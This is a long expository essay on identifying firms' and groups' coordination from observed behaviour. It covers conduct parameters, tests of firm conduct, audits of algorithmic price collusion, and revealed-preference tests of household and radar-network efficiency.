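Suppose two identical firms sell 20 units each. The price is $P = 100 - Q$, where $Q$ is their total output, so it is 60. If the firms take the price as given, each produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so marginal cost must be 60.

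Suppose two firms each sell 20 units at a price of 60, and each extra unit lowers the price by 1. If the firms are Cournot rivals, their quantities form a Nash equilibrium. One more unit then brings in 60 but loses the firm 20 on its other units, so it adds 40 to revenue, and marginal cost must be 40. If the firms collude to maximise their joint profit, they count the lower price on all 40 units, and marginal cost must be 20.

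A single equation covers all three cases:

$$P + \theta\, Q\, \frac{dP}{dQ} = MC .$$

Here $MC$ is marginal cost and $\theta$ is the conduct parameter, which is 0 for price-taking, $1/n$ for $n$ Cournot rivals and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example the equation becomes $60 - 40\theta = MC$. Every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 has a marginal cost that satisfies this equation, and seeing the same price and quantities every day does not narrow the range.

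Now suppose demand changes while costs stay the same. The table gives the price that each explanation predicts after three different changes.

| Explanation | Marginal cost | Demand rises: $P=120-Q$ | Customers double: $P=100-0.5Q$ | Demand rotates: $P=80-0.5Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cournot rivalry | 40 | 66.7 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Collusion | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

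In the last column, the new demand curve still passes through the old point, 40 units at a price of 60, but it is half as steep. Price-takers have no reason to change their output. For a Cournot rival, an extra unit now adds 50 to revenue instead of 40, which is more than the unit costs, so it expands. For the cartel, an extra unit now adds 40 to revenue and costs 20, so it expands more than the Cournot rivals would. The new price is therefore different under each of the three explanations, and observing it is enough to tell them apart.

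Doubling the number of customers separates nothing. Under all three explanations the firms sell twice as much at the old price.

### Why a rotation works and a shift may not

The upward shift in demand also seems to separate the explanations, but only because we assumed in the table that marginal cost is the same at every level of output. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed what happens without that assumption. In the next table, marginal cost varies with the firms' total output.

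| Explanation | Marginal cost | $P=100-Q$ | $P=120-Q$ | $P=80-0.5Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | $20+Q$ | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Cournot rivalry | $20+0.5Q$ | 60 | 70 | 56 |
| Collusion | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The three explanations now predict the same price and output after the upward shift in demand, and they would do so after any other parallel shift. Under such shifts, a cartel with constant marginal cost behaves exactly like price-takers whose marginal cost rises with output. The explanations still give different predictions when the demand curve rotates.

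The algebra is short. Let demand have slope $-b$ and let marginal cost be $\beta_0+\beta_1 Q$. The conduct equation then gives

$$P=\beta_0+(\beta_1+\theta b)\,Q .$$

Parallel shifts in demand move the market along this line, so the analyst can learn its slope, $\beta_1+\theta b$, but not how much of it comes from cost and how much from conduct. In the example the line is $P=20+Q$ and $b=1$, so $\beta_1+\theta=1$. A rotation of demand changes $b$ and gives a second equation. If $b$ falls to 0.5 and the firms respond by selling 60 units at a price of 50, the new line has slope $(50-20)/60=0.5$, so $\beta_1+0.5\,\theta=0.5$. Together, the two equations give $\theta=1$ and $\beta_1=0$, a cartel with flat costs.

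Bresnahan suggests that the price of a substitute good could rotate demand, since it affects how readily buyers switch when the price of the original good rises. He gives buyers' income as an example of a variable that only shifts demand. He expects the argument to hold when the curves are not straight, and leaves the exact conditions to a companion paper by Lawrence Lau.

Economists relied on Lau's conditions for decades. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, a paper they revised in January 2026, show that his theorem is wrong and replace it. If $X$ stands for the outside factors that move demand, conduct and marginal cost are unidentifiable exactly when demand has the form

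$$P(Q,X)=Q^{\alpha}\,r(X)+s(Q),\qquad \alpha\neq-\tfrac1\theta .$$

The outside factors only raise or lower the whole curve when $\alpha=0$, as in the parallel shift, and change only its steepness when $\alpha=1$, as when the number of customers doubles. The analyst can recover conduct with any demand function outside this family. Matsumura and Otani show that one outside factor is enough if it changes both the height and the steepness of demand, and that two factors can be enough together if one changes the height and the other the steepness. Lau's theorem had implied that a single factor would almost never be enough.

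Their proof assumes that the analyst already knows the demand function, that there are no unobserved shocks, and that the factors moving demand do not affect costs. The last assumption matters most. Suppose the firms are Cournot rivals with a marginal cost of 40, so that after the rotation they sell 53.3 units at a price of 53.3. Someone who believes they are price-takers can still fit the data by supposing that marginal cost fell from 60 to 53.3, and someone who believes they collude can suppose that it rose from 20 to 26.7. The rotation rules out these explanations only if whatever rotated demand did not also change costs.

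The same reasoning applies to agents other than firms. A change in the environment is informative if it alters the agents' incentives by an amount that depends on how they coordinate, while their utilities stay fixed. For example, the steepness of demand is irrelevant to a price-taker, matters somewhat to a Cournot rival and matters most to a cartel. Revealed preference tests of Pareto efficiency use changes in budgets in a similar way. In each case the analyst must know from another source that the change did not affect the utilities, because behaviour alone cannot show this.

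### Objections to the conduct parameter

Kenneth Corts objected in 1999 that the estimate can be wrong when the firms' true behaviour lies outside the equation, and Matsumura and Otani accept the point. For example, firms in a repeated game may sustain the cartel quantity through threats and still produce an estimate different from 1. Or suppose a cartel with a marginal cost of 20 agrees on a price of 60 and does not renegotiate when demand rotates. The price stays at 60 and sales stay at 40. Price-takers with a marginal cost of 60 would have produced the same result, so the analyst estimates $\theta=0$ for a perfect cartel. To avoid this error, the analyst has to assume that the firms re-optimise in each period according to the equation, which is itself an assumption about coordination.

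It is also unclear what an intermediate value of $\theta$ means. The parameter comes from a model in which each firm has a conjecture about how its rivals will react, and at equilibrium these conjectures generally do not match the rivals' actual reactions. One alternative foundation gives each firm an altruism level $\lambda$ towards its rival. For two identical firms this gives

$$\theta=\frac{1+\lambda}{2},$$

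so Cournot rivals have $\lambda=0$, a cartel has $\lambda=1$, and price-taking corresponds to pure conflict, $\lambda=-1$. An estimate of $\theta$ near zero therefore fits two indifferent firms that ignore their effect on the price, and also two hostile firms that are well aware of it.

### Checking implied costs against accounts

Data on the firms' costs would solve the duopoly problem. The profit on the last unit is 0% of the price under price-taking, 33% under Cournot rivalry and 67% under collusion, so even a rough accounting figure could tell these three cases apart.

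Nevo (2001), in *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, applied this idea to an industry with high profits and a reputation for near-collusive pricing. He estimated demand for 25 brands of breakfast cereal in up to 65 US cities over 20 quarters. From demand alone he calculated the margin, $(P-MC)/P$, that each of three kinds of conduct would imply:

| Assumed conduct | Median margin | 95% confidence interval |
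|---|---|---|
| Each brand sets its own price | 35.8% | 24.4–46.4% |
| Each firm sets the prices of all its brands | 42.2% | 29.1–55.8% |
| All 25 brands maximise joint profit | 72.6% | 62.2–97.2% |

The actual margin, estimated from accounting data, was about 46%. Nevo concluded that the firms were not colluding on prices. He attributed their high margins to customers' attachment to particular brands, and to the fact that a firm with many brands loses less by raising the price of one, because some customers switch to its other brands.

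Nevo acknowledges that the accounting figure is crude. He brackets it with a lower bound of 31%, from the prices of supermarkets' own brands, and an upper bound of 64.4%, from census data. That upper bound falls just inside the confidence interval for collusion. The result also depends on the demand model. Under a simpler model that restricts how customers switch between brands, full collusion implies a margin of only 54%, and Nevo reports that he could not have rejected collusion. So a wrong model of demand can lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the sellers coordinate.

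Nevo did not test for collusion among only some of the firms or brands. Michel, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber (2023), in *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the U.S. RTE Cereal Industry*, later found strong evidence that cereal makers partially coordinated prices before a merger in 1993. After the merger, pricing was on average consistent with each firm setting its own brands' prices independently. It later became more aggressive, with median wholesale margins under 5%. Partial coordination is compatible with Nevo's rejection of full collusion, but it makes "not colluding" too strong a summary of the industry.

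Conduct can also change quickly. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) keeps the same hypotheses about cost and demand and varies only the assumed conduct. It finds that collusion fits 1954 and 1956, while competition fits 1955, a year of unusually high sales and low prices. An analyst who pooled the three years and assumed constant conduct would have had to attribute the low prices of 1955 to something else, such as a temporary fall in costs.

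### Testing one form of conduct against another

Usually there are no reliable accounts. Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Firm Conduct*, turn the idea behind the demand rotation into a statistical test. Each candidate model $m$ implies a markup $\Delta_m$ over marginal cost, and subtracting it from the price $p$ gives the cost that the model needs. The analyst then picks an instrument $z$, a variable that affects markups but has no connection with the unobserved part of costs, such as the number of rival products on the shelf. After removing the effect of observed cost factors, the true model satisfies

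$$\mathbb E\big[z\,(p-\Delta_m)\big]=0 .$$

A wrong model tends to violate this condition, because it can fit the behaviour only if costs change with something that should not affect them. In the duopoly, an analyst using the wrong model has to infer that marginal cost rose to 26.7 when only demand rotated.

One way to use the condition is to test each model by itself and reject it if the correlation is not zero. Duarte and colleagues warn that with enough data this rejects every model, including the true form of conduct, since the analyst's demand model is never exactly right. They recommend a test by Rivers and Vuong that compares two models. If $\hat L_m$ measures how badly model $m$ violates the condition in a sample of $n$ observations, the test statistic is

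$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\big(\hat L_1-\hat L_2\big)}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the sampling noise in the difference. A large positive value favours model 2, and a large negative value favours model 1. They liken this to deciding on the "preponderance of the evidence" instead of beyond reasonable doubt.

The comparison fails if the instruments barely affect the markups, because then both models will fit well. For example, if a chain charges one price across hundreds of towns, a rival's costs in one town have almost no effect on that price, whether or not the firms collude. A failure to reject would then result from the choice of instrument and would not be evidence about conduct. Duarte and colleagues provide a statistic, $F$, for detecting when this may be a problem.

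An application of the method to yogurt used 205,123 observations from 1,309 American stores in 2010. It compared five models of who sets the shelf price and how manufacturers and retailers share the profit. The model in which manufacturers collude implied negative marginal costs for 32% of the observations, so it was ruled out without a formal test. The other four were tested one at a time and all were rejected, with test statistics between 315 and 575 against a critical value of 5.99.

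The pairwise comparisons were more useful, but they depended on the instruments. Using the number of competing products, or the age and income of local customers, the test selected a model in which manufacturers set retail prices and pay retailers a fixed fee. A set of instruments based on how similar the products are excluded none of the four models, and its $F$ values, between 1.8 and 6.2, showed that it had little chance of doing so. (For the number of products, they were between 100 and 205.)

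Duarte and colleagues conclude that manufacturers set the retail prices, whereas an earlier study of yogurt by Sofia Villas-Boas concluded that retailers do. But when Duarte and colleagues used rivals' transport costs as the instrument, which was strong for this pair of models, the direct comparison slightly favoured the retailers' model ($T=-1.99$, just past the usual threshold of 1.96). Once they took all the comparisons into account, this result was too marginal to exclude the manufacturers' model.

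Comparing models can only identify the best of those considered. In one example, the firms are Cournot rivals, but the analyst compares only price-taking and a Nash equilibrium in prices. Using rivals' costs as an instrument then favours price-taking, while using product characteristics can favour the equilibrium in prices. It is therefore better to run a separate test with each kind of instrument. Disagreement between strong instruments is a sign that something is wrong with the models, and pooling the instruments would hide that disagreement.

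### Auditing algorithms with unknown costs

Regulators face the same problem with software that sets prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites research on the German petrol market, where prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched to algorithmic pricing. The paper proposes an audit that does not require the regulator to know a seller's costs or choose the most likely explanation. Under its standard, called plausible non-collusion, a seller passes if its prices would have been good for it individually at some plausible cost.

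The measure of "good" is calibrated regret. Suppose a seller with marginal cost $c$ charged price $p_t$ in round $t$, and would have sold $x_t(p)$ units at price $p$ given what the other sellers charged. A rule $\sigma$ replaces each price the seller used with another, for instance "whenever you charged 10, charge 9". The regret is the average profit that the best such rule would have added:

$$R(c)=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

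The regulator calculates this for every plausible $c$ and takes the lowest value. This is the comparison that defines a correlated equilibrium, with the seller's own prices in place of the mediator's recommendations. Sellers can therefore pass even if their prices move together. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then, and Hartline and colleagues do not want to count this as collusion. Each seller can also pass whatever the others do, even if they collude.

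Prices held up by the threat of retaliation produce regret at the seller's true cost, because the calculation keeps the rivals' recorded prices fixed and so leaves out the retaliation. But the regulator does not know the true cost, so colluding sellers can look like competing sellers with higher costs. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers might charge 0.60 and 0.66. Competing sellers with costs of about 0.26 and 0.38 would charge those same higher prices, so the colluders pass the regulator's test if demand never changes.

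Changes in demand help here too, because the same cost has to explain the seller's behaviour before and after the change. If the duopoly is a cartel with a marginal cost of 20, each firm sells 20 units before the rotation and 30 after it. A Cournot rival would need a marginal cost of 40 to choose the first quantity and 35 to choose the second, so no single cost eliminates the regret. But the most favourable cost, about 36.7, lowers each firm's average regret per period from 106 at the true cost to 2.1, which is half a percent of the profit the firm would appear to be making. A regulator would need a strict threshold and a lot of data to catch this cartel.

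Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the loophole and a similar one for sellers that ignore information that would have led them to charge less. They defend the audit by comparing it with American antitrust law, where courts cannot observe sellers' intentions and generally require evidence of an explicit agreement. They suggest that when sellers have to enter their costs into a platform's pricing tool, the regulator could hold sellers to those figures.

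The original audit also depends on how much a seller would have sold at prices it didn't choose. The seller's algorithm therefore has to try every price occasionally and record the probability of choosing each one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement to try every price. When the data leave a seller's regret uncertain, the regulator uses the highest value consistent with the data, so gaps in the seller's record count against it.

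Hartline and colleagues also explain why the audit should not use a weaker and more familiar kind of regret, which compares the seller's record only with charging one fixed price throughout. An opponent can manipulate an algorithm that meets only this standard into charging more than the competitive price. But they show that the stricter standard still leaves the main loophole open, because an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are.

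## Testing for Pareto efficiency before recovering utilities

A regulator auditing a pricing algorithm looks for one cost that explains the seller's prices both before and after demand changes. Similarly, economists record what a consumer buys at several sets of prices and look for one utility that explains all the purchases, without assuming a formula for it. If none does, there is no utility to recover. The group version of this test checks whether there are utilities, one for each member, that would make the group's choices Pareto-efficient.

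### One agent with a budget

Clara and Dan each buy apples and bread on two days. On day 1 an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and on day 2 an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1.

| | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 basket | 4 apples, 1 loaf | 1 apple, 4 loaves |
| Day 2 basket | 1 apple, 2 loaves | 4 apples, 1 loaf |
| Spending on day 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of the day 2 basket at day 1 prices | 5 | 6 |
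| Spending on day 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Cost of the day 1 basket at day 2 prices | 9 | 6 |

On day 1 Clara spent 6 when she could have bought her day 2 basket for 5, so she must prefer the day 1 basket. Her choice on day 2 doesn't contradict this, because the day 1 basket would then have cost more than she spent. On each day Dan could have bought the other day's basket and had 3 left over. His first choice implies that he prefers the bread-heavy basket, and his second implies the opposite.

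To state the general condition, write $p_t$ for the prices at observation $t$, $q_t$ for the basket and $p_t\cdot q_t$ for its cost. A purchase of $q_s$ directly reveals a preference for it over $q_t$ if $q_t$ was affordable at the time, that is, if $p_s\cdot q_t\le p_s\cdot q_s$. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that whenever a chain of such preferences leads from $q_s$ to $q_t$,

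$$p_t\cdot q_s\;\ge\;p_t\cdot q_t .$$

In words, the agent never buys $q_t$ when something it has revealed to be at least as good costs less.

A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that an agent who satisfies GARP behaves exactly as if it were maximising some utility in which more is better, so constant utilities don't count. The data satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ that solve Afriat's inequalities:

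$$u_s-u_t\;\le\;\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(q_s-q_t)\qquad\text{for all } s,t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of basket $q_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the marginal utility of money at observation $t$. If the agent chooses $q_t$ to maximise a smooth, concave utility within its budget, the gradient of that utility at $q_t$ is $\lambda_t p_t$. The inequalities follow because a concave function never lies above its tangent plane.

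Clara's two inequalities reduce to $\lambda_1\le u_1-u_2\le 5\lambda_2$, which has many solutions. Dan's are $u_2-u_1\le-3\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-3\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

It is less obvious that GARP guarantees a solution for any number of observations. Krishnamurthy gives a short proof for data without ties. Under GARP there is always an observation, such as Clara's day 2, at which every other basket was too expensive. If we set it aside and the remaining observations already have their numbers, we can give the missing basket a utility low enough to satisfy the other observations' inequalities and a $\lambda$ large enough to satisfy its own. Adding the observations back one at a time in this way completes the list.

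Any solution gives a utility for all baskets, including those the agent never bought:

$$\hat U(q)=\min_t\big\{u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(q-q_t)\big\}.$$

Each observation contributes a plane, and the utility of a basket is the height of the lowest plane above it. With $u_1=3$, $u_2=1$ and both $\lambda$s equal to 1, Clara's utility for $a$ apples and $b$ loaves is

$$\hat U(a,b)=\min\{a+2b,\;2a+b\}-3 .$$

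Her baskets score 3 and 1, and nothing she could have bought for the same money on either day scores higher.

This utility is continuous, concave and increasing by construction. So if any increasing utility fits a finite record, a concave one does too, and we can never tell from the record that the agent's true utility isn't concave. With $T$ observations the test is a linear program with $2T$ unknowns and about $T^2$ inequalities, which a computer solves easily.

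### A group with one budget

Suppose Dan was actually shopping for a couple, Ann and Bob. Ann eats only bread and Bob eats only apples. Each of them is consistent, and only their split of the money changes. They spend 9 each day, with 8 going to Ann's bread on day 1 and 1 on day 2.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008), in *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behavior*, turned this idea into a test, which became the basis of their 2011 journal article. At observation $t$ a group buys the basket $q_t$ and divides it into shares $q_t^i$. Efficiency again means that, for some Pareto weights $\mu_t^i>0$, the shares maximise

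$$\sum_i\mu_t^i\,U^i(q^i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_t\cdot\sum_i q^i\le p_t\cdot q_t .$$

The weights, unlike the utilities, can change from one observation to the next. The analyst sees the prices and the total, and perhaps part of what each member consumed. Cherchye and colleagues call these observed parts assignable quantities, written $\hat q_t^i$. For example, a survey might record each person's clothing but not who ate the bread.

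They prove that when every good is private, the group's choices are efficient for some concave utilities if and only if the analyst can divide each $q_t$ among the members so that each share is at least as large as its observed part and each member's shares satisfy GARP.

One direction of the proof is simple. If a member could do better with the money spent on its share, the group could make that member better off at no cost to the others. For the other direction, suppose the shares satisfy GARP, so that each member has a solution to Afriat's inequalities and a utility built from planes. Give member $i$ the weight $1/\lambda_t^i$. For any other division $z^i$ that the group could afford,

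$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_t^i}\big[U^i(z^i)-U^i(q_t^i)\big]\;\le\;\sum_i p_t\cdot(z^i-q_t^i)\;\le\;0 ,$$

so no other division gives a higher weighted sum. The analyst therefore doesn't need to search for the weights, because they come out of each member's own inequalities.

Letting the weights change makes a large difference. If the weights were the same every day, the couple would behave like one person whose utility for a basket is the highest weighted sum of their two utilities that they could get from it. Their total purchases would then satisfy GARP, which Dan's baskets violate.

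The remaining difficulty is that the shares are unknown. Afriat's inequalities multiply the unknown $\lambda_t^i$ by unknown shares, so they are no longer linear. Cherchye and colleagues work with GARP instead and introduce a switch $b_{st}^i$, equal to 0 or 1, for each member and each pair of observations. A switch at 1 means that member $i$ has revealed a preference for its share at $s$ over its share at $t$. With $y_t=p_t\cdot q_t$ for the group's total spending and $y_t^i=p_t\cdot q_t^i$ for member $i$'s part of it, the conditions are

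$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_i q_t^i=q_t,\qquad q_t^i\ge\hat q_t^i,\\
&y_s^i-p_s\cdot q_t^i\;<\;y_s\,b_{st}^i,\\
&b_{su}^i+b_{ut}^i\;\le\;1+b_{st}^i,\\
&y_t^i-p_t\cdot q_s^i\;\le\;y_t\,(1-b_{st}^i).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line describes the possible shares. The second requires a switch to be on whenever the member could have afforded its share from $t$ at observation $s$. The third makes these preferences transitive, and the fourth is GARP. The data pass if some choice of shares and switches satisfies all the conditions.

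This is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general software exists. But the number of switches grows with the square of the number of observations. *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* (Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues, 2016) proves that testing groups in this way is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset of this kind.

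Households also share goods such as heating. The analyst knows how much of a shared good each member consumes, since everyone gets all of it, but not how much it is worth to each of them. These unknown values are personal prices, which must add up to the market price, and a similar program works. If any good may be partly private and partly shared, both the prices and the quantities are unknown, and Cherchye and colleagues use a weaker condition, which all efficient groups satisfy but some inefficient groups may too.

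The test with private goods doesn't require the members to be selfish. If each member also cares about the others' utility, any outcome that is efficient for them is also efficient for selfish members with the same tastes, so the test cannot distinguish caring members from selfish ones.

### How much data a rejection needs

Dan's baskets show that two goods and two observations can be enough to reject utility maximisation by a single agent. An analyst who sees only a couple's total consumption can never reject Pareto efficiency with just two observations or just two goods. With two observations, Ann could have consumed everything on one day and Bob everything on the other. With two goods, Ann could have consumed all of one and Bob all of the other, and someone who consumes a single good cannot violate GARP. By the same two divisions, the analyst cannot reject Pareto efficiency for a group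 of $n$ members if the data contain at most $n$ observations or at most $n$ goods.

Three goods and three observations can be enough to reject Pareto efficiency for a couple. Suppose they buy one unit of a different good each day, and that day's good costs 3 while the other two cost 1 each. Each day at least one of them gets half or more of the purchase, so over three days one of them must get at least half twice. On each of those two days, this person's share cost at least 1.5, while their share from the other of the two days would have cost at most 1. That violates GARP, however the couple divided the goods. With $n$ members, the same argument works for $n+1$ goods and $n+1$ days if each day's good costs $n+1$ and the others cost 1.

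These examples treat all goods as private. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) derived the minimum numbers for a general model in which members can share goods and affect each other's consumption.

Even a partial record of who consumed what makes Pareto efficiency easier to reject. Suppose the analyst of Dan's baskets learns that Ann ate all four loaves on day 1 and all four apples on day 2. Each day, her share cost at least 8, and her share from the other day would have cost at most 6. The couple therefore fails the test after two observations, whatever happened to the remaining apple and loaf.

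The test can also reveal who got what when the analyst has no individual records at all. In an example by Cherchye and colleagues, a couple buys one unit of a single good on each of three days. With one choice of numbers, the prices are:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 of good 1 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1 of good 2 |
| Day 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 of good 3 |

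The couple passes only if one partner gets more than 95% of the purchase on day 1, the other gets more than 95% on day 2, and each gets between 45% and 55% on day 3. The totals don't show which partner got more on day 1. If the analyst knows it was the wife, then she must have got more than 95% that day, and the husband more than 95% on day 2. Few real budgets will vary in a way that allows such narrow bounds on each partner's share.

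### Evidence from Russian couples

*Nonparametric Tests of Collectively Rational Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2008) applied these tests to couples in the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which interviews the same households repeatedly. The paper had eight observations for each household, so it could test every couple separately without assuming that similar couples have similar tastes.

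*Opening the Black Box of Intra-Household Decision-Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005), an early version of this work, compared several models of the household. The data rejected the standard model, in which a couple behaves like one person with one utility, but not the most general efficient model or a large class of more specific ones.

*Collective Household Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2010), a later review, cautions that the general model may fit simply because it rules out so little, since it allows any good to be private, shared or both. It therefore also tests three stricter models, in which all goods are shared, all are private, or each is one or the other. Most couples were consistent with these too, which is better evidence for efficiency because stricter models are easier to reject. But if the same couples can pass both when all goods are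 assumed to be private and when all are assumed to be shared, their purchases reveal little about which goods they actually share.

Adding records of who consumed what made the tests of the stricter models significantly more powerful and narrowed the range of possible shares. A couple either passes or fails, and the basic version of the tests makes no allowance for a misremembered purchase, so a failure may reflect an error in the survey data rather than how the couple makes decisions.

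### A network of radars

Snow and colleagues apply the test for private goods to radars that track a moving target and share a limited supply of power. The target plays the part of the analyst. Its probe $p_t$ describes how erratically it moves in each dimension, and the response $q_t^i$ of radar $i$ describes how precisely that radar measures each dimension. Together the radars must satisfy

$$p_t\cdot\sum_i q_t^i\;\le\;1 .$$

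The probe therefore acts as a price list and the power limit as the household's income. The target changes the prices by changing how it moves. It observes the network's total response and at least part of each radar's response, and these observed parts are the assignable quantities.

The target first runs the mixed-integer program and continues only if the program has a solution. The solution includes a complete set of shares. With the shares fixed, Afriat's inequalities are linear again, so the target can solve them for each radar separately and build that radar's utility from planes, as for Clara.

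The linear limit here is a modelling assumption, whereas a shopper's prices can be observed. For a single radar, Krishnamurthy justifies the limit as a cap on how precisely the radar may track the target. If the real limit has a different shape, efficient radars could fail the test. Krishnamurthy also describes a version of Afriat's theorem for a single agent with a known nonlinear limit, although the utility it reconstructs may not be concave.

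Snow and colleagues simulated three radars, two dimensions and ten observations. They drew each component of the probe at random between 0.1 and 1.1, and gave the radars these utilities for precisions $x$ and $y$ in the two dimensions:

| | Utility | Pareto weight |
|---|---|---|
| Radar 1 | $xy$ | 0.3 |
| Radar 2 | $x+y$ | 0.3 |
| Radar 3 | $\sqrt{x}\,y$ | 0.4 |

The target saw the radars' exact total response, but only a random fraction (between 10% and 100%) of each radar's own response. The data passed the test, and Snow and colleagues reconstructed a utility for each radar and plotted its contours next to those of the true utility.

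By the theorem, data from efficient agents will pass, so this part of the simulation mainly checks the software. The case is also easy because the weights never change, so the network behaves like a single agent and its total response would pass Afriat's original test. Doubling the power of radar 1 or radar 3 more than doubles its utility, so the exact optimum gives all the power to one radar at each step, which is radar 2 for about 97% of the possible probes. We can learn nothing about the utility of a radar that gets no power, so a better simulation would use concave utilities, under which the radars would usually share the power.

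For the second part, Snow and colleagues generated 100 datasets in which every radar responded at random, regardless of the probe. The test wrongly passed 5 of them. With so few datasets, the true rate of false passes could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. This rate also applies only to random behaviour. Radars that each pursue their own interest would respond to the probe, and some of them would pass without any agreement between them.

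All 95 rejections must have depended on the partial readings of individual radars. There were only two dimensions, so without those readings the program could have assigned all the precision in one dimension to radar 1 and all the precision in the other to radar 2, and every dataset would have passed. An analyst who can measure only the total response of three agents needs at least four dimensions and four observations before the test can reject any dataset.

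(Anyone who wants to repeat the test should take the program from Cherchye and colleagues. The version in the radar paper has wrong subscripts in two of the conditions, and as printed it would pass practically any data. The software that rejected 95 datasets cannot have had this error.)

### What the recovered utilities can predict

The utility built from planes is one of many that fit, for two reasons. First, choices under a budget reveal only an order of preference, so the heights on a contour plot of a recovered utility mean nothing by themselves, and only the shapes of the contours can be right or wrong.

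The second is that different preference orders can fit the same purchases. Clara's inequalities allow $u_1-u_2$ to be anything from 1 to 5 when both $\lambda$s are 1. If the difference is 1, the reconstructed utility ranks 1 apple and 4 loaves above 4 apples and 1 loaf. If it is 4, the ranking is reversed. An analyst who needs a single utility can take a point near the centre of the feasible set, as Krishnamurthy suggests, but the choice between these two rankings then comes from the method, not from Clara's purchases.

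The analyst can predict Clara's choices without deciding which of the possible utilities is hers. For a new probe, the analyst keeps every response that would still satisfy GARP when added to the record. Suppose an apple now costs 1, a loaf costs 3 and Clara has 7 to spend, which is just enough for her old basket of 4 apples and 1 loaf. She could buy any number of loaves up to $2\tfrac13$ and spend the rest on apples. But any such basket with more than one loaf would have cost less on day 1 than the 6 she spent on the old basket, so choosing it now would violate GARP. The analyst can therefore predict that she will buy at most one loaf and at least 4 apples.

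For groups, the analyst adds the new observation to the mixed-integer program and leaves its shares unknown. This gives much weaker predictions, because the Pareto weights at the new probe are unknown too. For Ann and Bob, the couple behind Dan's baskets, it gives no prediction, because they might spend everything on bread if Ann decides, everything on apples if Bob does, or buy any mix of the two.

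Cherchye and colleagues show that the analyst can narrow the range by limiting each member's share of the budget, and that the program stays linear with these limits. If Ann eats only bread, Bob eats only apples and each controls at least a third of the money, they will spend between a third and two thirds of it on bread.

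## What passing a coordination test shows

A group passes the test for Pareto efficiency if some utilities and Pareto weights would make its choices efficient. Passing is evidence of coordination only if agents that don't coordinate would usually fail. In the setting of the radar study, where all agents face the same prices and each cares only about its own share, agents that pursue their own interests without coordinating always pass.

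### One test for each agent

Suppose the analyst sees every agent's response $q_t^i$ in full, as Snow and Krishnamurthy assume for their drones. By their theorem, the responses are efficient exactly when each agent $i$ has numbers $u_t^i$ and $\lambda_t^i>0$ that satisfy

$$u_s^i-u_t^i\;\le\;\lambda_t^i\,p_t\cdot(q_s^i-q_t^i)\qquad\text{for all } s,t .$$

Each inequality contains only one agent's numbers, apart from the prices $p_t$, which are the same for everyone. The test for three drones is therefore Afriat's test for a single shopper, applied to each drone separately. An agent that maximises its own utility within its own budget, without knowing that the others exist, will pass, so a group of such agents always passes the test for coordination.

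A hundred strangers shopping separately in a supermarket would also pass a coordination test, provided each has stable tastes. Since they all face the same prices, each shopper buys apples and bread until he or she is willing to swap one for the other at the market rate. No trade among the shoppers could make one better off without making another worse off.

Conversely, an efficient group whose members share nothing but a budget chooses as if it had divided the money and each member had spent their part alone. Cherchye and colleagues use this idea to describe efficient groups by each member's share of the income. Coordination and separate self-interest therefore fit exactly the same datasets, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

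Self-interested independent policies can explain every dataset that passes the coordination test. This follows directly from Snow and Krishnamurthy's theorem, but they do not draw the conclusion. They write instead that a radar operator can use the test to find out whether drones are coordinating or whether "independent, uncoordinated policies" could explain their behaviour.

Drones that each maximise their own utility would behave independently, so a definition of coordination needs some link between them. The link used here is a limit on how precisely the radar can measure the drones on average. This limit does not affect the inequalities, because the analyst can rescale the prices at each observation until the group's total spending equals the limit. The test therefore assumes, without checking, that the drones share a limit.

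The test is easier to pass when the analyst observes less of each agent's response. The mixed-integer program then accepts any division of the total that satisfies the inequalities. Self-interested agents therefore pass, because their true division satisfies the inequalities.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. With full observation, it means at least one agent's choices don't fit any stable utility for its own share. One erratic drone is enough to make a well-coordinated swarm fail, and so is one whose preferences depend on what the other drones are doing, because the model doesn't allow for such preferences.

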